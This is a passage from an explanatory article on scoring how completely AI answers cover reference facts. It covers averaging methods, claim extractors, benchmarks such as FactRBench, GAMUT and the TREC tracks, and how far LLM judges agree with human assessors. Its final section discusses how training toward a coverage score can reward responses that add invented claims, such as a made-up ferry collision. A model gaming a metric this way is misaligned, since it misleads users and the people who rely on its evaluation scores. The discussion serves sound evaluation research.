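The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong statement does compared with a missing one, so no calculation can establish it. Stating the wrong drug dose is much worse than omitting the dose, but getting a ferry's opening year slightly wrong is hardly worse than leaving it out. Reporting the contradiction rate next to plain coverage, as Dorm and Vesterbacka do, lets readers apply their own penalty.

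### Averaging over questions

A test usually has many questions, and their reference answers have different numbers of elements. One way to combine the results is macro-averaging, which scores each question and averages the scores, so every question has equal weight. The other is micro-averaging, which pools the elements from all the questions and divides the number covered by the total, so every element has equal weight.

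Suppose a test has two questions, one about the Tarnmouth ferry and one about the town's history. The reference answer to the ferry question has 4 verifiable elements, and the reference answer to the history question has 16. System A answers the ferry question perfectly, and System B does better on the history question.

| | Ferry question | History question | Average of the two scores | All elements pooled |
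|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 ÷ 4 = 100% | 6 ÷ 16 = 38% | 69% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| System B | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% | 63% | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |

System A scores higher on the average, and System B scores 20 points higher on the pooled score. Both results are correct, but the average would be more useful to someone who asks one question at a time and is as likely to ask about the ferry as about the town's history.

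Pradeep and colleagues average scores over queries. The usual reason, given in *CalibratedRubric* (2026), is that questions with many criteria would otherwise dominate the result. The number of elements also depends partly on how finely the grader splits the reference answer, and pooling elements across questions would let that choice affect a question's weight. The disadvantage of averaging is that questions with few elements get coarse scores. If a question has two elements, one disputed verdict moves its score by 50 points.

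Real tests can mix the two methods. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers found by AI research agents with sets chosen by experts. It pools papers across surveys to calculate recall, but calculates precision for each survey and then averages the results. Averaging recall as well would raise the agents' scores by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points and leave their ranking unchanged. The choice matters more when, as in the Tarnmouth example, one system is better on short reference answers and another on long ones.

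If a formula allows negative scores, the grader also has to decide when to replace them with zero. The medical benchmark HealthBench gives some criteria negative points for harmful or undesirable behaviour. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench's official method averages the conversation scores, then raises a negative average to zero. Two conversations that score 80% and −40% average 20%. The cancer-care study replaces negative scores with zero before averaging, so the same two scores would become 80% and 0%, and average 40%. Averaging first is better for detecting dangerous answers, because a very bad response can still lower the overall score.

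## What do coverage scores show that precision hides?

Researchers have measured how far precision and recall diverge in practice, both for claim extractors and for models' answers.

### Four claim extractors

In the original experiment, Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors, VeriScore, DnD and SAFE. All four used GPT-4o to extract claims from BingCheck, the set of 396 Copilot answers that the annotators labelled. The researchers excluded fragments, preambles and other unusable sentences, along with those Claimify classified as ambiguous, which left 5,900 of the 6,490 sentences. The element-level comparison used about 4,800 of these, the 81% on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed.

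Precision here again reflects how well the claims exclude unverifiable material, not whether they are true. The claim counts are for the whole dataset.

| Extractor | Claims extracted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 98.6% | 56.1% | 71.5% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 81.2% | 92.2% | 86.3% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 81.7% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 96.7% | 87.6% | 91.9% |

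VeriScore ranks first by precision but last by recall. It extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences that contained a factual claim, and it dropped details from sentences it did process. A fact-checker relying on it would never see 44% of the verifiable information.

DnD missed very few verifiable elements, but it also explicitly included about 80% of the unverifiable ones. SAFE included about 74% of them and Claimify 11%. A fact-checker using DnD or SAFE would waste searches on opinions and might count them as unsupported facts. About 11% of DnD's claims also didn't follow from the source text, which neither score in the table measures. Claimify had almost the same recall as SAFE with half as many claims.

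The comparison uses only one dataset of chatbot answers and one model, GPT-4o, which extracted the claims, listed the elements and judged the coverage. If GPT-4o tends to miss a certain kind of detail, that detail may be absent from both the claims and the list of elements, and the omission would not lower any extractor's score. Metropolitansky and Larson also built Claimify, the winning method. Its prompt and the prompt that lists the elements both use a version of the CleanTech example, which gave Claimify an advantage in matching the test's standard for what is verifiable.

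Excluding the ambiguous sentences helped Claimify too, because it deliberately extracts nothing from them, but the effect is probably small. The researchers removed 590 sentences. About 520 of these (8% of the dataset) were unusable, which leaves roughly 70 ambiguous ones. Including them might lower Claimify's recall by a point or two, which could put it below SAFE but still far above VeriScore.

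### Precise answers that miss the point

The same gap appears in models' answers. Liu and colleagues built FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 real user questions, to measure precision and recall together. One user asked why English was not the official language of the United States even though official documents are written in it. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English is the most widely spoken language but that the country has no federally mandated official language. The answer had 100% precision but 34% recall. It never explained why, though the reference facts included the worry that an official language would exclude immigrants.

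It is hard to know how much such an answer leaves out, because nobody can list everything relevant to an open question. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 racing, where timing data record every tyre change and finishing position. Fixed rules turn the data into a list of the facts that matter for each strategic decision. For example, if a driver stopped for new tyres before a rival in order to overtake him, the list includes the lap on which each driver stopped, whether the move worked and how much time it gained.

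The benchmark has 7,253 such decisions from 157 races, in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Santillana gave six models the data for a sample of 207 decisions and asked them to explain each one. Precision here is the share of a model's claims that the data support.

| Model | English: precision | recall | F1 | Portuguese: precision | recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
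| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

The study's headline result comes from Portuguese, where Grok 4.3 was the most precise model, at 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and ranked last by F1. It was the most precise by only 0.001 and last by only 0.009. The result doesn't hold in the other two languages. In Spanish, Grok was again the most precise model but ranked second by F1, and in English it ranked first by F1.

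Claude Sonnet 4.6's result in Portuguese is stronger evidence. It had the lowest precision of the six models and by far the highest recall, so ranking the models by precision alone would have put the most informative one last. The other five each had a precision of at least 0.85 and covered about half of the facts.

Comparisons between models are less reliable in English. A platform's content filter blocked about a third of the English questions for Grok and DeepSeek, so their scores come from a smaller set. In every language, the precision scores are somewhat too high because the checker ignores any claim that doesn't fit one of its fact types. One model got perfect precision even though it named a driver and described his title fight, neither of which was in the data it had received.

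Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, using 150 official records per language and five of the models. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision (0.86) and the highest recall (0.85). The other four had a precision above 0.9 but covered only about half of the facts in each record, even though a record contains just a few facts, such as temperature, wind and chance of rain.

### Omissions and errors

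Tests on health records show especially clearly how omissions compare with errors. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine models on 508 questions about patients' medical histories. A model wrote the questions and reference answers from de-identified hospital notes, and physicians checked them. A typical answer needs five facts, which can be scattered across years of notes.

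Recall ranged from 0.28 to 0.78, depending on the model and on how it searched the notes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result but still missed more than a fifth of the facts. Precision, defined here as the share of the response's facts that also appear in the reference answer, was even lower, at 0.17 to 0.63. But when the researchers compared the responses to 50 questions with the patients' notes instead, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to the notes. A doctor who spot-checked the statements in these responses would find almost nothing wrong, and would discover the missing facts only by reading the notes as well.

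Chen and colleagues tested 14 models on GAMUT, the benchmark of questions about photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. The table shows the verdicts for five of the models.

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 52.1% | 11.5% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
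| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Every model omitted far more than it contradicted. The ratio was about seven to one for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about fifteen to one for Claude Opus 4.8, which had the lowest contradiction rate of all 14 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro met more checks than Claude Opus 4.8 and would rank above it on completeness alone, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher because GAMUT's formula penalises contradictions and weights checks by importance.

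Some of the omissions happened because a model didn't recognise the subject of the photograph. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the questions to name the subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7% and GPT-4o's rose from 34.2% to 56.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 6.8 points and fell from third place to fifth. A low GAMUT score can therefore reflect poor image recognition as well as an incomplete answer, though even the best model still omitted elements when the question named the subject.

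Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checks, and it was the main judge. The ranking was identical with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, so Gemini's grading doesn't seem to have been biased towards its own answers. But both judges used the same checks, which could still be biased towards the kinds of facts Gemini models tend to mention. Human annotators revised the checks, which should reduce this risk.

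A model can also omit something that is easy to miss, such as a disagreement between sources. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which reliable sources conflict. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and others give 27 August. They tested 32 models, which had to answer from memory, and a complete answer had to include both accounts.

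Kimi K3 did best, giving both accounts on 52.4% of questions and only one on 45.3%. It failed on 2.4%, either because it gave neither account or because it included a wrong answer. A test that accepted either date would score it at nearly 98%, while counting each account as an element would give it an average coverage of about 75%. Newer models did not always give more complete answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both accounts on 45.0% of questions, compared with 50.2% for GPT-5.5, and their failure rates were almost the same.

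### Do longer answers cover more?

Writing more is not always a good way to raise recall. Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 questions from LongFact (which covers 38 topics) and 200 prompts from LongForm (which is based on web texts). For each prompt, they retrieved documents, extracted reference facts from them and checked the model's claims against the same documents.

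On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer, and GPT-4o mini made about 38. Gemini's recall was less than two points higher (44.4% against 42.6%), while its precision was ten points lower (28.6% against 38.6%). Most of its additional claims were either not on the reference list or not supported by the documents.

In the Formula 1 study, Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, including pit laps, tyres and positions. Their average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Santillana concludes that low coverage isn't just a result of vague prompts. Surprisingly, though, Grok's recall fell from 0.84 to 0.27. The answers are worth checking by hand before drawing conclusions from this drop, because failed claim extractions in an earlier run had counted as zeros and briefly reversed a ranking, until Santillana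 fixed the problem and scored the answers again.

Short answers can be complete if a model has learned which facts to include. After training on example explanations, the small model Llama 3.2 1B covered 97% of the Formula 1 facts with an average of 5.6 claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 84% of them in Portuguese with 11.7 claims. The small model had an advantage, because its training examples came from templates that state exactly the facts on the scoring list. What it learned may not carry over to other explanations.

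Jafari and colleagues also found that models are better at including the few most important facts than the full set. An unweighted coverage score can therefore understate how good an answer is for a reader who mainly needs the essentials.

### How the reference list affects the gap

Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for the biographies and the LongForm prompts. On LongForm, for example, GPT-4o mini had 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall. But on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

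The absolute numbers are also very low, with a best precision of 14.1% on biographies. A claim counted as correct only if the retrieved documents supported it, and the documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the rest, so the other 86% of claims were not necessarily false. Both scores rely on so few documents that the difference between them depends partly on what the search happened to find.

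FactRBench shows how much recall can change with the source of the reference facts. Liu and colleagues took 649 of its questions from people's conversations with chatbots and 447 from Reddit forums. For the chatbot questions, they compiled the reference facts from four language models' answers, keeping only those that a web search supported. For the Reddit questions, they took the reference facts from popular human-written answers.

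| Model | Precision, chatbot questions | Recall, chatbot questions | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.1% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 16.9% |

Precision fell by only a few points on the Reddit questions, while recall fell sharply. GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied reference facts for the chatbot questions, which probably inflated its recall there. Its recall was more than 14 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B's on those questions but slightly lower on the Reddit questions. Recall also fell sharply for Mistral 123B and Qwen2.5 32B, which supplied no reference facts, so models being scored against their own facts can't fully explain the drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that people's answers vary much more than models' answers. If so, a reference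 list written by models will make other models' answers look more complete than they would to a human expert.

Two ways of measuring coverage can give quite different scores for the same sources and answers. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* reports a manual check of 50 outputs from each of three methods. The lists of covered and missing information were fully correct in 48% of outputs with atomic statements, 66% with questions and answers, and 88% with the simple method of asking a model what is missing. However, the simple method was more sensitive to the choice of model. The average accuracy of the question-based method hardly changed across five models.

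The researchers then used the two better methods to grade five open-weight models on 500 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each model received three relevant web texts and an instruction to answer comprehensively. The most complete, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.83 when the judge was asked what was missing and 0.71 with the question-based method. Qwen 2.5 72B came last with both, at 0.73 and 0.66. The gap between gpt-oss-120b's two scores is larger than its lead over Qwen with either method. The question-based method probably gives lower scores because it finds more small facts to ask about. By either measure, the models left out at least a sixth of the relevant information, although they had been given the sources.

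Newer systems that search for their own sources still have large gaps on broad research tasks. In *DRBench Pro*, 16 research agents wrote reports on 144 topics, with about 300 criteria per topic. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall coverage, at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%. The criteria came from links between Wikipedia articles, and the agents saw only a general research question, so a good report could reasonably leave many out. Coverage also varied with the choice of sources, as Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a setup that could search only Wikipedia.

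Coverage scores can be much higher when the reference list contains only essential elements. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8% in *DRBench Pro*. At TREC 2026, Zendel and colleagues entered a research agent that ran on the same model. The agent covered 89.2% of the vital nuggets on one set of 17 questions, which tied for the best result in the track, with reports that averaged 834 words.

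## How far do the verdicts agree with human judgment?

A coverage score combines many small verdicts, usually made by a language model. Some researchers compare these verdicts with people's one by one, and others test whether the model and the people rank systems in the same order. The model can match people's ranking even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong, as long as its mistakes affect all the systems about equally.

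### The audit of 806 verdicts

Metropolitansky and Larson audited their coverage judge on the same 80 sentences they had used to check the elements. They set aside the four sentences with faulty elements and reviewed the judge's labels for the other 76, across all four claim extractors. They disagreed with 25 of the 806 labels, or 3%. In 24 of those cases, the judge had credited an element that the claims did not cover. In the remaining case, the one about a "very interesting" question, the judge had failed to credit an element that the claims did cover.

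They attribute the 24 errors mainly to three causes. One is the judge's use of outside knowledge. In the example about Google's most popular products, no claim covered the popularity of Gmail, Google News or Google Maps, so the judge must have supplied that information itself. Another is combining claims that, even together, don't cover the element, as in the example about music and dopamine.

The remaining cause is a lost relationship between claims. In the example, the element is that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases by delivering corrected genes to the affected cells or tissues. The separate claims are that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases, that it delivers corrected versions of faulty genes, and that it targets affected cells or tissues, but none of them identifies the delivery as the way the treatment works. This error is the most debatable of the three because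 many readers would make the connection themselves.

The judge's error rate is 3%, but nearly all the errors involve missing elements, which the judge is supposed to find. The audit does not report how many elements were missing. Suppose the judge labelled a fifth of the 806 (161) as not covered. Adding the 24 it wrongly credited and subtracting the one it wrongly rejected gives 184 missing elements, of which the judge would have overlooked 13%.

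Agreement is likely to be lower when the judge compares a response with a reference answer, because the two texts share less wording. The 806 labels also come from only 76 sentences, so one awkward element could produce several errors. The researchers reviewed labels the model had already assigned, and people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. In a separate check of whether claims followed from their source, they labelled the sample without referring to the model's answers, which is a harder test for the model.

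### Rankings at TREC 2024

The largest comparison of rankings comes from the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human scores for 45 runs on 56 queries. A run is one system's full set of answers. For 36 queries, NIST assessors edited a machine draft of the nuggets, and for the other 20 they wrote the nuggets themselves. In both cases, they then judged the answers without seeing any model's verdicts.

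The study measures agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. Four systems make six pairs. If two rankings order five of those pairs the same way and one differently, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

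When GPT-4o both wrote the nuggets and judged the answers, its ranking of the 45 runs had a tau of 0.887 with the human ranking based on edited nuggets. Both rankings used Vital Strict scores, and they ordered about 56 of the 990 pairs of runs differently. GPT-4o's ranking had a lower tau of 0.727 with the human ranking based on handwritten nuggets, which means they ordered about 135 pairs differently.

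The lower figure is partly due to the smaller number of queries. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the queries with edited nuggets, tau fell from 0.887 to 0.826. The rest of the gap may arise because edited nuggets still resemble the machine's draft, and therefore also the nuggets in the automatic evaluation.

Agreement was much weaker on individual queries. When Pradeep and colleagues calculated tau separately for each query, the average was between 0.360 and 0.539, depending on the nuggets and the scoring formula. The next table converts some of the Vital Strict figures into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

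| What GPT-4o did | What the study ranked | Human nuggets | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote nuggets and judged answers | Runs, over all queries | Edited | 0.887 | 94% |
| Wrote nuggets and judged answers | Runs, over all queries | Handwritten | 0.727 | 86% |
| Wrote nuggets and judged answers | Answers to one query, on average | Edited | 0.490 | 75% |
| Only judged answers | Answers to one query, on average | Edited | 0.662 | 83% |

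Guessing would put half of the pairs in the same order, so 75% is only halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Agreement was higher in the last row, where GPT-4o was given the edited nuggets and did only the judging. This suggests that much of the disagreement on single queries comes from the choice of nuggets rather than from judging whether an answer contains them. That is encouraging for anyone who already has a reference answer, because a person has decided what a complete answer should contain before the judging starts.

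### The trouble with partial credit

In that study, the model and the assessors judged the same answers against the same nuggets, and their individual verdicts show where they disagree.

| Nuggets | Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | NIST assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| Edited | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Handwritten | NIST assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
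| Handwritten | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o chose "partial support" almost three times as often as the assessors on the edited nuggets (18.7% against 6.6%) and five times as often on the handwritten ones. Even if GPT-4o chose this label every time the assessors did, the assessors gave either full credit or none in at least 65% of the edited-nugget cases where GPT-4o gave partial credit.

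Full credit was more dependable. With edited nuggets, the assessors and GPT-4o both gave it in 23.8% of cases. The assessors agreed in 88% of the cases where GPT-4o gave full credit, but GPT-4o agreed in only 67% of the cases where the assessors gave it. Under strict scoring, the two disagreed on about 15% of all verdicts, and GPT-4o was stricter in more than three-quarters of those.

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the model is somewhat stricter than people. The table supports this for full credit but not for partial credit, since GPT-4o was slightly less likely than the assessors to give a nugget no credit. It seems to have given partial credit in doubtful cases where the assessors gave either full credit or none.

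### Why one judge was generous and the other strict

Metropolitansky and Larson's judge gave too much credit, while the TREC judge gave too little full credit. Both judges were GPT-4o, so the difference probably comes from their instructions and from the people who checked the verdicts.

One likely reason is that the labels differ. Metropolitansky and Larson's judge had no middle option, and its prompt counted an element as covered if the claims strongly implied it, so a near miss such as the gene therapy example had a good chance of full credit. Under the TREC prompt, a near miss could be labeled "partial support", which scores zero under strict scoring.

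The human judges also applied different standards. Metropolitansky and Larson checked whether the claims logically established each element, and they rejected one inference even though the only extra fact it needed was that Gmail is popular. The NIST assessors judged answers against nuggets they had written or edited themselves, so they knew what each nugget was meant to capture and could accept an answer that made the same point loosely. The same judge could therefore seem generous when compared with Metropolitansky and Larson but strict when compared with the NIST assessors.

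Neither study isolates these causes. Pradeep and colleagues warn that another model or prompt might behave differently. They also did not measure how often two assessors would disagree, so it is unclear how much of the 15% disagreement would also occur between two people.

### Newer judges

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* provides that human comparison and tests more recent models. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing a model's output with one yes-or-no criterion. Of these, 1,615 are about research reports and the rest about coding tasks. Two groups of annotators independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

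The benchmark scores judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on criteria the output fails. A judge that always answers yes scores 50%, however many criteria the outputs meet. Balanced accuracy therefore detects the kind of bias towards yes verdicts found in the 806-verdict audit better than a plain error rate does.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on research reports |
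|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% |

The best judge did about as well as a trained annotator. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because the final labels came from their own work. On criteria about facts, which are the closest to coverage, Gemini scored 93.8%. However, the researchers removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or made up of several independent conditions. Real reference answers will include some elements like these, so the judges would probably do worse on them.

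The researchers found two common patterns in the leading judges' mistakes. Judges sometimes accepted fragmentary evidence as meeting a whole criterion, and sometimes added a requirement that the criterion did not contain, such as particular wording. A judge's strictness also depended on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory, but permissive on research reports, where it accepted near-matches. Someone choosing a judge should therefore test it on the kind of text it will grade.

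Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar scores but made different mistakes. On research reports, the errors of any two of them overlapped by only 16.1% on average. Asking one judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict gave a modest improvement on reports, but repetition can't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time. Because the leading judges' errors overlap so little, a vote among different models might correct more of them, but the study tested only repeated votes by the same model.

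Prompting for strict or flexible matching did not reliably help on research reports. In a test on a fifth of the items, telling Kimi K2.6 to require explicit and complete satisfaction lowered its score by 4.0 points, while a flexible prompt to accept equivalent wording raised it by 1.8. The same flexible prompt lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 2.5 points.

### Do different judges produce the same ranking?

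Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same GAMUT ranking as judges, and their scores for each model differed by less than two points. Chen and colleagues also tried the open-weight model Qwen3-VL 235B as a judge. Its scores were 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini's, but it ranked the models in broadly the same order.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not depend on the judge and that no judge favours its own answers. The results for Qwen leave some doubt about both conclusions. Qwen3-VL 235B scored itself 11.0 points higher than Gemini did, a larger increase than it gave any other model. The second-largest increase, 9.3 points, was for the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B, which rose from twelfth place to tenth.

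| Model | Gemini as judge | Qwen3-VL 235B as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 67.0% | +8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 38.8% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 44.0% | +11.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.3% | 22.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7% | 23.0% | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 9.6% | +4.5 |

Favouritism is one possible explanation, and another is that the judge overlooked contradictions. According to Gemini's verdicts, the two Qwen models contradicted the reference more often than any other models, and GAMUT penalises contradictions heavily, so overlooking them would help the Qwen models a great deal. But Llama 3.2 11B had nearly as many contradictions as the larger Qwen model and gained only 4.5 points, so this explanation does not fit perfectly either. Until someone separates the two effects, it is safer to use a judge from a different family than the models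 it compares.

GAMUT's comparison shows that the two stronger judges applied the same checks in much the same way. It doesn't show that their verdicts match human judgment, because it includes no human verdicts on the answers and two models can make the same mistake.

### Results from TREC 2025

The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* reports much weaker agreement in a more recent comparison with human judgment. NIST assessors wrote the nuggets and marked which ones each short report contained. An automatic judge based on Llama 3 70B then scored the same reports with the same nuggets. The two rankings by nugget coverage had a tau of 0.549, meaning that about 77% of pairs were in the same order.

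Tau counts a swap between two almost identical systems as heavily as one between a good system and a poor one. The organisers therefore also used a version that discounts swaps between systems with similar scores. This version gave an even lower value, 0.417, so near-ties don't explain the weak agreement. The system with the highest automatic coverage, 0.500, had a human score of 0.176, and human assessors scored 14 other systems higher.

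The automatic judge also gave much higher scores than the human assessors. It gave the organisers' baseline system a coverage of 0.498, while the assessors gave it 0.227. Part of this gap comes from RAGTIME's rule that citations must support each nugget. The automatic judge accepted 77% of the baseline's sentences as supported, while the assessors accepted 55%.

The human scores were partly a model's, because a fault in assigning the work left about a third of the citation checks undone and GPT-5 Mini filled them in. It was so strict that the resulting scores were almost perfectly correlated with scores that treated every unchecked citation as unsupported. The true human coverage may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.227. RAGTIME is still a warning that human-written nuggets don't guarantee agreement if the judge is weak or also has to assess citations.

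The other TREC track, on retrieval-augmented generation, compared model and human judgments of how well retrieved documents addressed a query. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports that a group of models ranked whole retrieval systems much as the NIST assessors did, with more variation on individual queries. The pattern is the same as in 2024, although these judgments concern documents rather than nuggets in answers.

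### Having people choose the nuggets

Since the choice of nuggets affects agreement so much, some researchers want people to choose them without a machine's draft. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that people who review a model's proposals tend to accept them, especially under time pressure. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) adds that nuggets drafted by a model and filtered by people can still be traced to the model. If so, part of the 0.887 at TREC 2024 may reflect the model's agreement with its own draft. Assessors spent an hour editing each list, which suggests that they didn't simply approve it, but they still started from the model's draft.

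The annotation tool in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation* reverses the order of work. An expert first reads several systems' answers, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or writes notes. A model then turns the notes into a consistently worded nugget. In the example, the expert notes a "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity", and the model rewrites this as a question about how global demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert can edit the wording.

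Before accepting a nugget, the expert can see which passages the judge would match to it and how well each one matches, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the judge misses a passage that clearly makes the point, the expert can reword the nugget. This could prevent some disagreements before scoring starts. The author of a reference answer could do the same by running the judge on a few sample responses.

The tool's last step is riskier. The expert checks whether the ranking that the nuggets produce matches their own impression of the systems, and can change the weights. This may expose a badly worded nugget, but it also lets the expert adjust the test until it confirms what they already believed. It would be better to check the ranking on a separate set of answers that the expert had not seen while writing the nuggets. The tool is still a prototype, and the work reports no figures for how well its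 verdicts agree with people's.

### Whole rankings and single answers

The TREC 2024 results show why a judge can rank systems well but be unreliable on a single answer. The edited lists had 14.1 nuggets on average, and GPT-4o disagreed with the assessors on about 15% of strict verdicts, or roughly two nuggets per answer. Those two disagreements can change an answer's score by 14 points. Many of these errors cancel out over dozens of queries. GPT-4o's general strictness doesn't cancel out, but it has less effect on the ranking because it lowers every system's score.

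Votes by ordinary users show the same difficulty with single answers. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay et al., 2025) analysed about 5,100 comparisons from Search Arena, a website where people see two AI answers to a question and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1 wrote nuggets for each question and scored both answers, and scores within 0.07 of each other counted as a tie.

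The nugget scores favoured the same answer as people did in 54.7% of cases where people preferred answer A and 52.5% of cases where they preferred answer B. In the remaining cases, the scores were tied or favoured the other answer. With three possible outcomes, this agreement is clearly better than chance, but it is far too unreliable for predicting which of two answers a particular person will prefer.

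People may also vote based on clarity, length or style, so these votes don't measure coverage alone. Disagreement can also come from a vague question. One user typed only "Potatoes" and preferred an answer about cooking methods and varieties, but an answer about history and nutrition had the higher nugget score. Agreement was somewhat higher on questions that required a lot of knowledge, at 58.8% for A and 55.7% for B. A reference answer would help with a question like "Potatoes", because its author has to decide which interpretation the response should address.

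The evidence therefore supports using automatic verdicts to compare systems over many questions if the judge has agreed well with people on similar material and the gap between the systems is not small. It does not support comparing scores from different judges, because switching judges moved GAMUT scores by up to 11 points and the RAGTIME baseline's coverage more than doubled under the automatic judge.

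For a single answer, the list of verdicts is more useful than the score, because a person can check each verdict against the text. If the judge behaves like GPT-4o in the TREC study, the best place to start is the elements marked as partly covered, since most of those verdicts differed from the assessors'. If it behaves like Metropolitansky and Larson's judge, whose mistakes were nearly all too generous, it is better to start with the elements marked as covered.

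## What does the score miss, and can it be gamed?

A coverage score depends only on whether a response contains the elements on the list, so two responses with the same score can differ greatly in accuracy, clarity and length. A person who reads a few responses will notice most of these differences. They matter more when someone trains a model to raise its score, because training favours any response that scores well, whatever its other faults.

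### False additions

Suppose the chatbot adds a third sentence to its answer about the Tarnmouth ferry: "The service closed after a collision that injured twelve passengers." No such collision happened. The answer is now much worse, but it still scores 50% because it covers the same two of the four verifiable elements.

The grader would mark a wrong closing date as "contradicted" but not the collision, because the reference answer doesn't mention accidents. To find invented additions, the grader needs a separate precision check that compares each claim in the response with outside sources.

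Listing likely errors in advance takes less work. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation* does this with "avoid" nuggets. Dorm and Vesterbacka of Redpine, a company that gives AI agents access to scientific papers, do something similar in their answer keys. One of their questions asks how frailty relates to stroke risk in patients with two heart conditions. The key has three required claims and a clause describing the most tempting overstatement. Under that clause, an answer is wrong if, for example, it recommends adjusting a patient's blood-thinning treatment based on frailty.

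However, their coverage and correctness scores use only the required claims, so an answer could give this advice and still get full marks. A grader who writes such a clause should have the judge check it and should report the result next to the coverage score.

### Good answers outside the reference

A true and relevant fact earns nothing if the reference answer omits it. If the ferry had also failed a safety inspection in 2019, a response that reported this would score no higher than one that left it out. A response also gets credit for repeating an error in the reference answer. If the reference answer mistakenly gave the date as March 2018, a response with the correct year would get no credit for it.

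Even a careful author can write an incomplete reference answer, because reliable sources sometimes disagree. Pan and colleagues found that such sources give two different dates of birth for Mother Teresa. If the reference answer included only one, a model that gave the other would get no credit for it.

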